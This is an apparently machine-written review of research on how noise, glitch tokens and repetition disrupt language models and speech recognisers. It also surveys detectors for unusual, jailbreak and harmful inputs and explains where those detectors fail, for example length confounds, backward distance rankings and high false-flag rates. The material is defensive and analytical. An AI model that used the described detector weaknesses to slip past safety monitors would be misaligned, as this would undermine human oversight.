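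## From 2023: noise and repetition inside language models

Most deployed language models keep their weights fixed, so strange text cannot damage them the way static damaged the adapting classifiers. But it can still make them produce very strange output while it remains in the context. Since 2023, researchers have traced some of these failures to specific tokens, neurons and activations.

### Tokens that training left out

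A model's vocabulary is fixed before training. A program finds common strings of characters in a large sample of text and gives each one a token. If the model then trains on different text, some of these tokens may hardly ever appear. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found dozens of such tokens, now called glitch tokens, in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One was SolidGoldMagikarp, the name of a Reddit user who had posted a great many numbers in a forum devoted to counting. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat the name, it answered "distribute". Other tokens on their list produced evasions or insults.

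The likely cause is how training updates a model. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when the token appears in its input. Training text that does not contain the token provides no signal for adjusting those numbers, so the embedding of a very rare token stays poorly trained, and later layers receive numbers that they never learned to use. On the output side, each training step raises the probability of the correct next token and lowers the rest. A token that is almost never correct is nearly always pushed down, so the model can barely produce it even when asked to copy it.

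Glitch tokens are a rare case in which outsiders can be fairly sure that a model trained on the web has seen almost nothing like the input. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo automated the search for them and found such tokens in many other models. An operator can list glitch tokens in advance and block them, but this does not work for failures caused by repetition, which can start with an ordinary word such as "poem".

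### How a long repetition resembles a first token

In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word over and over, could stop and write unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data. Open models do something similar. After many copies of "poem", Llama 1 began a paragraph about the United States in the 19th century and then repeated that paragraph. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to a mechanism that models normally need for fluent writing.

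As a model processes a token, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The state of that list after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For token i, an attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each layer, computes a weighted average:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}=1$$

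Here v_j is a list of numbers computed from token j, and α_ij is the weight that token j receives. The weights must add up to 1 even if no earlier token is relevant. In practice a large share goes to the first token, called an attention sink, which absorbs spare weight while adding little to the result.

Yona and colleagues found that the sink forms in stages, which they describe in most detail for Llama 2:

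1. Heads in the first attention layer give most of their weight to tokens other than the one being processed. The first token has nothing before it, so all the weight falls on the token itself. This gives it a distinctive output, which acts as a mark.
2. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to the mark and add very large values to the first token's hidden state.
3. In later layers, this enlarged hidden state attracts a large share of the attention from other tokens.

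The mark really identifies a token that can attend only to itself. In a long run of "poem", the heads also attend to other tokens, but nearly all of them are "poem" too and supply the same v, so the average is almost exactly what a single "poem" would produce alone. The copies therefore receive the mark, the neurons enlarge their hidden states, and later layers treat many tokens in the middle of the text as if each were the first.

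### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues also proved that this confusion is unavoidable if the repetition is long enough. As more copies of one token follow a fixed prefix, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of that token alone.

For a single layer, the argument is short. The copies share the same v, so the output at the last one is

$$o=\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j v_j+\Big(1-\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j\Big)v$$

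A lone token's output is v. The repeated sequence's output differs from v only because of the attention weight on the prefix, which shrinks as the number of copies grows. If every token received equal weight, a ten-token prefix would get half the attention when ten copies followed it and 1% when 990 did. Real weights are unequal, but they depend on activations of limited size, so the prefix's share still falls at least in proportion to 1/n. The proof then extends this result through the remaining layers.

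Rotary position embeddings, which all the tested models use, don't help here because they change how much attention weight a token receives but not its value vector v. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector whatever the weights are.

The theorem does not give the number of copies needed to create a false sink. In the experiments, it was about 450 for Llama 1, 1,000 for Llama 2, 1,200 for Mistral 7B and 4,000 for Llama 3 8B. Repeating some words, including "dust", never created one in Llama 2. The way the first layer marks tokens was specific to Llama 2, but all four models had neurons that enlarged the marked tokens. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the counts are a poor guide to current systems.

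### Removing the false sinks

Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons caused the enlarged hidden states by setting the neurons' output to zero. The hidden states shrank sharply for both the first token and the repeated tokens. Switching the neurons off permanently would therefore remove the useful sink along with the false ones.

Their patch is more selective. While the model reads a prompt, the patch records a sink neuron's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, and copies that value to all later tokens, leaving the first token's high activation unchanged. While the model writes, the patch holds the neuron at the same low value so that no new sinks form.

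The patch hardly affected ordinary performance. Across three models and five standard tests, the largest loss was 1.83 percentage points and the largest gain 0.97. The evidence that the patch stops the wandering text is weaker, consisting of example outputs without a success rate. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem still applies to the patched model. Its first layer still cannot distinguish a very long repetition from a single token, although the most damaging consequence no longer follows.

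### Sparse autoencoders

A few neurons could explain the repetition failure, but most activations are harder to interpret. A single number in the residual stream usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, which researchers used to count active features in the story model trained without typos, tries to separate them. It turns a hidden state x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from z:

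$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz$$

Training chooses W, b and D to minimise

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, given by a column of D. Researchers look at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly, and if these have something in common, such as dogs or legal language, they call the entry a concept.

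Researchers can then measure how a model represents an input by counting the active concepts. But some autoencoders fix that number in advance, so it can rise only in those that don't.

### Recognisable concepts in random noise

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave 1.3 million images of random Gaussian noise to CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. They trained an autoencoder on the activations at each layer, using no real photographs. Then they ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through CLIP and found the 16 that most strongly activated each concept the autoencoders had learned. For many concepts, all 16 showed closely related things.

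Some of these directions could also steer the model. Suresh and colleagues added each direction to the activations of 32 unrelated photographs and counted it as steerable only if CLIP's label changed to the matching concept for all 32. A smaller but noticeable share passed, mostly in the early and middle layers.

So activations from pure noise vary along directions that the model also uses for real objects, though this does not mean that CLIP classified static as a dog. The matching test is fairly lenient, because photographs of similar things tend to have similar activations, and even a random direction might sometimes pick out a coherent group. The steering test is harder to pass by chance. The concepts also depended on the training run. Two autoencoders trained on the same noise shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers and 14% in layers five and six.

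In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained autoencoders on normal data and then scrambled the inputs. Cutting photographs into small patches and shuffling them activated up to 38 more concepts than the intact photographs, peaking at layer six of 12. Shuffling all the words in a text activated up to 81 more concepts in Pythia 160M, a small language model, peaking at layer nine of 12. Moving larger blocks of words had less effect. Shuffled words may activate more concepts because they fit many partial interpretations.

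They also tested whether these patterns predict errors. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, summarised 1,006 articles, and an automatic grader scored how far each summary departed from its source. A simple statistical model then used the concepts active while Gemma read each article to predict whether the summary would score worse than the median. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Concepts from layer 11 worked best, while those from layer 18, the final layer, were no better than chance.

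Turning off the ten most predictive concepts lowered the average error score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that drop may be regression to the mean, because these summaries were selected for their bad scores and almost any change might have improved some of them. The experiment links concepts to unfaithful summaries, but the articles were ordinary text, so it does not show that noise causes such summaries by activating extra concepts.

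### Typos in ordinary questions

The 2026 follow-up by Suresh and colleagues measured both how many concepts were active and how accurate the answers were on the same damaged questions. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the multiple-choice exam fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more concepts became active in its 19th layer. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos.

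GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when 5% of the words had a typo, and only 6.1 more when the share rose to 75%. One possible reason is that the model had memorised questions from its training data, and a single changed letter might disrupt its recall. The losses were similar but somewhat smaller on a version of the exam designed to exclude questions from training data, so memorisation could explain only part of the effect.

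Suresh and colleagues then tried to repair the activations by training Llama on passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed badly, each paired with a clean copy. The training made the concepts Llama activated on the noisy passages more like those it activated on the clean ones. The share of questions it answered exactly rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the noisy passages, and from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean ones. The gap between noisy and clean text narrowed by only about one point, so most of the gain probably came from Llama getting better at the task in general.

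### Sparser activations on harder questions

Another study from 2026 seems to point the opposite way. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, examined the hidden state of the last input token in the last layer, just before a model begins to answer. They measured how much of its squared activation lies in the largest k% of its numbers:

$$S_k(h)=\frac{\sum_{i\in T_k(h)}h_i^2}{\sum_{i}h_i^2}$$

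T_k(h) is the set of those numbers that are largest by absolute value. A higher S_k means a sparser state, with more of the activation concentrated in a few places.

Harder tasks gave sparser states on average, whether the difficulty came from harder mathematics problems, extra wrong options in a question, passages that contradicted what the model had learned, or contexts that grew from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Correlations were above 0.89 across the five difficulty levels of one mathematics test, but the trend was weak for individual problems. On a larger set, the correlation between difficulty and S_k for k = 10 was 0.13 in a model with 3 billion weights and 0.27 in one with 1.5 billion, so difficulty explained at most about 7% of the variation.

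Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. They trained a small language model from scratch on invented facts and tracked S_k for k = 5. S_k rose from about 0.28 to 0.32 while the model was learning the basic structure, then fell back to 0.28 as training continued. They propose that a model learns to spread its activation across many numbers for inputs it has learned well, and that it has only partly learned to do this for unfamiliar ones.

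Comparing the two lines of research shows how little they overlap:

| | More active concepts | Sparser hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Middle to late | Last |
| Measure | How many autoencoder concepts are above zero | How much activation lies in the largest raw numbers |
| Tokens | The whole input | The last input token |
| Input | Scrambled images or text, and typos | Mostly well-formed but harder questions |
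| Main models | CLIP, Pythia 160M, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 |

The count and the concentration can rise together even when both are measured on the same list of numbers. For example, changing (3, 3, 0, 0) to (9, 1, 1, 1) raises the number of active values from two to four and the largest value's share of the squared activation from 50% to 96%. A damaged input could likewise weakly activate many concepts while a few large values dominate the hidden state.

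The relation between difficulty and sparsity also depends on the layer. In the eighth layer of the 1.5-billion-weight model, Jin and colleagues found that the relation was weaker and reversed, with harder problems giving slightly less concentrated states. This fits only loosely with the finding of extra concepts in middle layers.

In the test closest to noise, a random word came before a simple question. The top 10% of activation values then held 82% of the squared activation, compared with 67% when a relevant sentence came first. The total size of the activations also fell by about a quarter, which resembles the weakened signals behind image classifiers' constant guesses. But a lone word also differs from a sentence in length and form, so its lack of meaning may not be the only cause.

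The findings therefore do not conflict, although nobody has yet shown that both effects occur in the same model on the same noise. To show this, researchers would have to apply both measures at every layer while gradually damaging one set of inputs. Until then, people building detectors based on activations cannot assume that higher activity or greater sparsity means a more unusual input in every layer.

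### Speech recognisers that write over silence

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, shows what these failures look like in a widely used product. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that people download Whisper's large-v3 version from Hugging Face about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. Whisper's encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into activations, and its decoder, a kind of language model, writes text from them. If the sound contains no speech, Whisper should output nothing, but it often writes a fluent sentence such as "thank you for watching".

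In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) attribute Whisper's hallucinations to its training data, 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody checked by hand. Some of the silence or music in that data was probably paired with text. When the sound carries little information, the decoder relies on what it has learned about likely text.

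The invented text is repetitive. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper produced words or numbers in 40.3% of 301,317 runs on audio without speech. Just 1,270 recurring outputs made up two thirds of these cases. A list of banned phrases would therefore catch many of them, but it would also delete those phrases when somebody actually says them.

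Other studies report much higher rates for the same model. Zolkepli tested three OpenAI versions and two that a Malaysian company, Mesolitica, had trained further, partly on audio without speech. The first three columns of results show how often each wrote words when nobody was speaking:

| Version | Silence | Music | Other sounds | Word error rate on clean English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 4.5% |
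| large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 3.5% |
| turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 3.5% |
| Malaysian-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 3.5% |
| Malaysian-turbo-v3 | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 10.6% |

The silence figures come from only 42 artificial clips of room noise, so a result of 61.9% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 75%. The rates also depend on what counts as invented text. Under the definition in *Calm-Whisper* (2025), which includes a lone full stop, the rate for all three OpenAI versions is 100% on every kind of sound.

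Aparin and colleagues used a different measure, how often Whisper's built-in filter would let a clip through, and got 86.9% for large-v3. The filter discards text only if Whisper both estimates a high probability of no speech and has low confidence in its transcription. Invented text often passes because Whisper assigns it high confidence, much as the early image classifiers did with static.

These rates are for audio with no speech at all, and the problem is rarer in ordinary recordings. A 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, cited by Zolkepli, examined more than 13,000 clips from recordings used in research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

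Developers who test Whisper only on clips cut to contain speech can miss how often it invents text on other recordings. Zolkepli searched for obvious cases, either long runs of one token or words where a separate detector found no speech. These appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a noisy collection from YouTube, but in only 0.4% of clips from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but whose clips are cut to contain speech.

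Repetition causes errors here too. Zolkepli tested models on clips in which a word or sound occurred a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, the turbo version wrote at least 18 times as many copies as the clip contained. The large-v3 version wrote no extra copies in at least 95% of clips, though it may have written too few in some of those. Nobody has shown that false attention sinks are responsible, and a decoder that copies its own recent output could produce the same extra copies.

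Aparin and colleagues found that they could predict from activations in Whisper's encoder which sounds would get past the filter. They used a sparse autoencoder to weaken the features associated with failure and strengthen those associated with success. This cut large-v3's rate from 86.9% to 27.3% and made transcripts of real speech only slightly worse. However, their measure relies on Whisper's own estimates, which the change could have altered more than it altered the text.

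Training on silence also reduces invented text, but it can make a model miss real speech. Malaysian-turbo-v3 invents the least text in the table, yet it recovered only 41.1% of short phrases that people actually spoke, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech. To fix this, Zolkepli trained on both silence where Whisper tends to invent a phrase and recordings of a synthetic voice saying that phrase. The best resulting model wrote words on one of the 42 silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On difficult real recordings without speech, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

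### Does robustness rise with competence?

Such failures may disappear as models improve. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 variants. The variants reworded the question, changed the worked examples, added random strings or altered the settings that control randomness. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

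Robustness rose almost in step with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variation across models and datasets. On film reviews, where all nine models were right 95% to 97% of the time, they gave 24 matching answers on 81% to 94% of the questions. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 24 would be right only 48% of the time, but models would normally exceed that figure because errors cluster on the hardest questions. Models of similar accuracy could still differ a great deal in robustness. On one reading test, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

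No kind of variation was consistently the most harmful. All the changes, including the random strings, which are a form of noise, were mild and left the correct answer the same. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for stronger attacks or for changes in meaning.

The typo experiments partly support this. The more accurate a model was on clean questions, the fewer points it lost when 5% of the words had a typo. Llama 3.1 8B lost 15.7 points, GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 and GPT-5-thinking-nano lost 4.8. But typos raised the number of wrong answers by 47%, 41% and 55% respectively, so GPT-5-thinking-nano, the most accurate of the three, had the largest relative increase in errors.

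Some malformed input has no meaning to recover. A model that reads better can work out what a misspelled question means, but a speech recognition model given silence has to recognise that there are no words to transcribe. Whisper large-v3, turbo and Malaysian-v2 all have a 3.5% error rate on clean English, but they write words for 61.9%, 59.5% and 35.7% of the silent clips, respectively. Malaysian-v2, which has the lowest rate, is the only one of the three that Mesolitica had trained further on audio without speech.

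## From 2023: detecting unusual inputs to language models

Operators may want to detect inputs that can mislead a model, such as typos, repetition or silence, before anyone relies on the answer. Many anomaly scores for image classifiers compare an input with the training data. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that this is impractical for language models because the training text, even when public, is too large to process again and so varied that a sample can misrepresent it. Detectors for language models therefore tend to use a reference set collected for one deployment, such as a few thousand ordinary customer requests.

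### Perplexity

The simplest score, perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts a text of T tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if each token were a choice among four equally likely ones. Gibberish usually has high perplexity, but strange text can also be easy to predict. After 20 copies of "poem", another "poem" is the obvious next token, so a run long enough to create false attention sinks would have very low perplexity. Image models had the same problem, giving higher likelihoods to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones.

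A model's own output can also be misleadingly predictable. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tested detectors on a model trained to summarise BBC news, using four other kinds of text as the unusual inputs. The table gives AUROC:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
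| Entropy of the summary | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the input | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AP-OOD on the input | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Perplexity did worse than chance at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles as unusual inputs. Earlier researchers had found that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responds to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like that is easy to predict, so it has low perplexity, which may explain the result.

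### Distance from normal activations

The third row of the table uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is borrowed from image classification. A language model produces a list of activations for every token in a text, so the usual method first averages these lists into one, then measures how far that average is from the average of normal texts.

Averaging a text's token vectors can hide what makes the text unusual. In a toy example from Hofmann and colleagues, every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unusual text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

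AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, token s with activations z_s gets the weight

$$a_s=\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta\,w\cdot z_r}}$$

where β controls how strongly the weights favor tokens that point along w. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the normal text's first token gets 98% of the weight, and the weighted average of w·z is 1.93. Both tokens of the unusual text have w·z = 0, so its average is 0 and the difference is easy to detect. With β = 0 the weights are equal and the method reduces to the ordinary distance. AP-OOD learns several such directions from normal texts and adds up the squared differences.

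Hofmann and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of normal articles. Their method missed 4.7% of the unusual texts on average, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method they tested. On English-to-French translation, it still missed 70%, down from 77%.

Shaheen and Mendelson instead examine how activations change from layer to layer. For requests within an agent's job, they record which sparse-autoencoder features are active in one layer and which follow in the next. Checking new requests for familiar pairs of features gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for single features. Their full method did well on broad topics, but with the smaller of their two models it did much worse on a dataset of 150 narrow customer intents, many of which activated the same features.

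### Modelling only typical traffic

Safety filters usually learn from examples of harmful text, which leaves them exposed to new kinds of attack. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, train a detector called T3 on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three networks convert each prompt to a point in space, and T3 compares that point's position with those of safe prompts. For example, it counts the safe prompts whose immediate neighborhood includes the new one. A statistical model then scores how unusual the combined results are.

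With the threshold set to catch 95% of offensive tweets, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts on one dataset and 3.5% on another. Ganguly and colleagues report rates of 75.2% and 61.7% for DuoGuard, a specialised filter, and 51.7% and 10.7% for Google's Perspective API. On a dataset of news comments, Perspective had a lower rate than T3, at 14.1% compared with 17.2%.

The test also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The safe examples were instructions written for AI assistants, while the offensive ones came from social media, so a detector could score well just by recognising social media posts. T3 did much worse on XSTest, where its two versions wrongly flagged 81% and 88% of safe prompts. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, the better version wrongly flagged 22%, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3.

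Two of T3's measurements also depend on the other prompts it is checking at the time, so a burst of attacks could change the score of an ordinary request that arrives with them. Speed is less of a problem, since checking the output every 20 tokens slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%.

### What a conformal threshold promises

Every score needs a threshold, and the conformal p-values used to monitor streams can supply one. For a new input with score A and n normal inputs that the operator has put aside, the exact p-value is

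$$p=\frac{\#\{i: A_i\ge A\}+1}{n+1}$$

and the detector flags the input if p is below a chosen limit ε. With 999 reference scores and a limit of 5%, the detector flags an input if fewer than 49 of those scores are at least as high. For an input as normal as the references, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it while catching almost no anomalies. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all normal inputs. If a tenth of customers write in Spanish and the detector flags half of their messages but nobody else's, the overall false alarm rate is still 5%.

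The guarantee requires the reference inputs and new normal inputs to be exchangeable, and they no longer are when the stream changes. Suppose an airline collects its reference messages in spring and a snowstorm closes its main airport in December. The detector may flag most of the legitimate messages about stranded passengers, and the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, combined a conformal threshold with an unusual score. They switched off a layer's most active neurons, five at a time, until a second model judged that the answer had changed. They expected answers to familiar questions to withstand the loss of more neurons. Combining three layers gave AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.91 for a model specialised in eye medicine, and 0.95 and 0.96 for one specialised in mental health. The mental-health model exceeded the higher false-alarm limits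 they tried, which they attribute to unrepresentative reference data.

In their comparison, the reported AUROC for one layer of the eye model rises from 0.53 to 0.77 when scores are converted to p-values. This is hard to explain, because the conversion leaves the order of the inputs unchanged and so should not affect the AUROC. Something else probably differed, such as the treatment of answers that never changed. The method also takes a lot of computation, because a single question can require more than a dozen extra answers.

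Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a cheaper score that they can compute before the model writes anything. They train a linear classifier on activations from whichever layer best separates normal requests from a sample of unusual ones, then set a conformal threshold using normal requests alone. The table compares it with the Mahalanobis distance in the same layer:

| Normal inputs | Test inputs | Classifier: AUROC | Classifier: rejected | Distance: AUROC | Distance: rejected |
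|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation data | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence-reasoning tasks | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| 38 banking intents | Paraphrases of the same intents | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

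In the last row, the guarantee holds for new inputs of the same kind. The row above it covers a different kind of input, 500 banking questions that a language model had reworded without changing what the customer wanted. The distance-based detector rejected all of them.

A method with a good AUROC can still catch nothing at a strict threshold. In the second row, the distance ranked unusual inputs above normal ones 84% of the time, but none of the unusual inputs scored high enough to be rejected. In the fourth row, the classifier could not tell one set of banking intents from another. It reached 0.96 in a different comparison on the same dataset, so its success seems to depend heavily on which examples it is trained on.

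SCOPE also runs a sequential test on the rejections to check whether a stream triggers more rejections than normal traffic would. The test can confirm that the traffic has changed, but when it used the distance, it raised an alarm on every stream of harmless paraphrases. Li and colleagues made their streams by shuffling stored inputs, and they acknowledge that real traffic may drift or react to the detector.

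### How text length can inflate a score

Anomalous and normal texts often differ in ways that have nothing to do with the anomaly. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, examined one of these, length. Saghir sorted texts into groups of similar length and drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each group. All four scores in the table come from the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The figures are AUROCs before and after matching:

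| Score | Spam, all lengths | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all lengths | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Trajectory distance | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

Input-D²H, which combines the scatter of a text's token activations with their movement between layers, fell from the best score on spam to barely better than chance. Input-TV's score rose, so length differences can also hide a useful signal.

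Matching discards many texts. For the trajectory distance, only 30% of the spam data remained, so the matched results apply only to lengths found in both spam and normal messages. An operator whose spam is longer could still use length as a clue, but counting tokens would take far less computation than the trajectory distance.

### Why a distance can rank inputs backward

The trajectory distance measures how far a text lies from normal texts, using nine features that describe how activations change from layer to layer. Even when hateful and ordinary tweets were matched for length, its AUROC was 0.444, so hateful tweets tended to look more normal than ordinary ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features, so the features did contain useful information.

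The reason lies in what a distance measures. Let μ be the centre of the normal reference texts, and let P be the matrix that weights each direction, as in the Mahalanobis distance. Take any group of texts with centre ν and covariance C. The position z of a text relative to the reference splits into two steps, from the reference to the group's centre and from there to the text:

$$z-\mu=(\nu-\mu)+(z-\nu)$$

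Squaring this distance gives three terms:

$$(z-\mu)^{\top}P(z-\mu)=(\nu-\mu)^{\top}P(\nu-\mu)+2(\nu-\mu)^{\top}P(z-\nu)+(z-\nu)^{\top}P(z-\nu)$$

Now average over the group. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from a group's own centre average to zero. The average of the last term is the trace of PC, the group's total spread with each direction weighted by P. So

$$\text{mean squared distance}=\underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^{\top}P(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{centre}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{tr}(PC)}_{\text{spread}}$$

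A group can therefore be closer on average even if its centre is farther away, provided its members are tightly clustered. Suppose four normal texts sit at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and two anomalies sit at (1.2, 0.2) and (1.2, −0.2). A vertical line at 1.1 separates the groups perfectly. But each normal text has a squared distance of 2 from the middle of the square, while each anomaly has 1.48 (1.44 for the centre plus 0.04 for the spread). A distance score would rank both anomalies as more normal than every normal text, giving an AUROC of 0.

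The hateful tweets had a lower mean squared distance from the reference than ordinary tweets. Their centre was farther away, which added 0.38, but they were more tightly clustered, which subtracted 2.08. On spam, both the centre and the spread increased the distance, and the score worked.

Saghir then stretched the hateful group in feature space until its spread matched that of the ordinary tweets, without moving its centre. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. Spam had to be shrunk to match, which lowered its AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. Spread therefore affects the ranking, but operators can't use this adjustment as a fix, because they would need to know which texts were anomalous before adjusting them. The identity also concerns averages, whereas AUROC compares individual texts, so the two can occasionally disagree.

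Saghir fixed the features in advance, and the reversal appeared again on toxic news comments (0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435). It is far from universal, since five of ten other datasets gave results clearly above chance and the other five were inconclusive. The models were small, with at most 4 billion weights. Nobody knows why some kinds of text cluster so tightly. T3's success on offensive tweets does not contradict these results, because its safe examples came from a different source.

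### Detectors that fail on new data

Training a classifier on labelled anomalies avoids the backward ranking, but the classifier may learn patterns specific to its training set. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this in detectors that use activations to predict whether an answer is unsupported by its source. These detectors flag bad answers rather than unusual inputs, but they use the same kind of signal.

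One popular test set, RAGTruth, mixes three tasks. When one model described structured data, 86% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with about half in the other two tasks. Flagging every answer from the structured data task, without looking at its content, gave an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP, a leading detector.

When Dubanowska and colleagues moved detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, another set of questions, performance collapsed:

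| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Scores that need no training cannot learn such shortcuts, but their results are also modest. Liu and colleagues adapted a score from image classification that measures how close a model is to choosing a different token. On commonsense questions, it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for perplexity.

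### Monitoring slices of traffic

A score too noisy to judge one input may still work on a large group of inputs. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) estimate the quality of a model's answers across a slice of traffic, such as all coding questions. They record the model's uncertainty at each token as it writes, using only the 20 most likely alternatives, which many commercial services reveal. A small classifier predicts each answer's quality from that record, and they average the predictions over the slice.

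Averaging cancels random errors, but not errors that are all in the same direction. If each prediction is typically off by 0.4 and the errors are independent, the average over 1,000 answers is typically off by only about 0.013. In their tests on science and mathematics, the accuracy of slice estimates was almost unrelated to how well the classifier distinguished individual right answers from wrong ones.

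After the classifier was trained on one easy and one hard set of problems, its estimates closely tracked accuracy on eight other sets, with correlations of at least 0.90 for eight of nine models. The estimates were less reliable for ordinary conversation, where the target was a judge model's score across 11 categories of request. They clearly tracked that score for only four of the nine models, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.91, and for one of the others the correlation was −0.22. Adding length to the classifier changed the four successful results by at most 0.01, so length did not explain them.

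An operator would therefore need to check the method on their own model first. The method also measures quality only after the model has answered, so it cannot block an input.

### Noise added to a model's own activations

If a model could tell that its own processing had gone wrong, an operator might be able to ask it. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, tested a narrow version of this idea in *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*. They gave models two clean sentences and disturbed the activations of one, either by setting random activations to zero (dropout) or by adding random numbers to them (Gaussian noise). They then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed.

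All four models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, reached at least about 80% accuracy once the disturbance was strong enough, and the two Qwen models reached 100%. To test whether the disturbance simply made the models name the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the researchers also asked easy questions about the sentences' topics, such as which one was about dogs. The models answered more than 95% of these correctly over a range of strengths at which they could locate the disturbance, which rules out that explanation.

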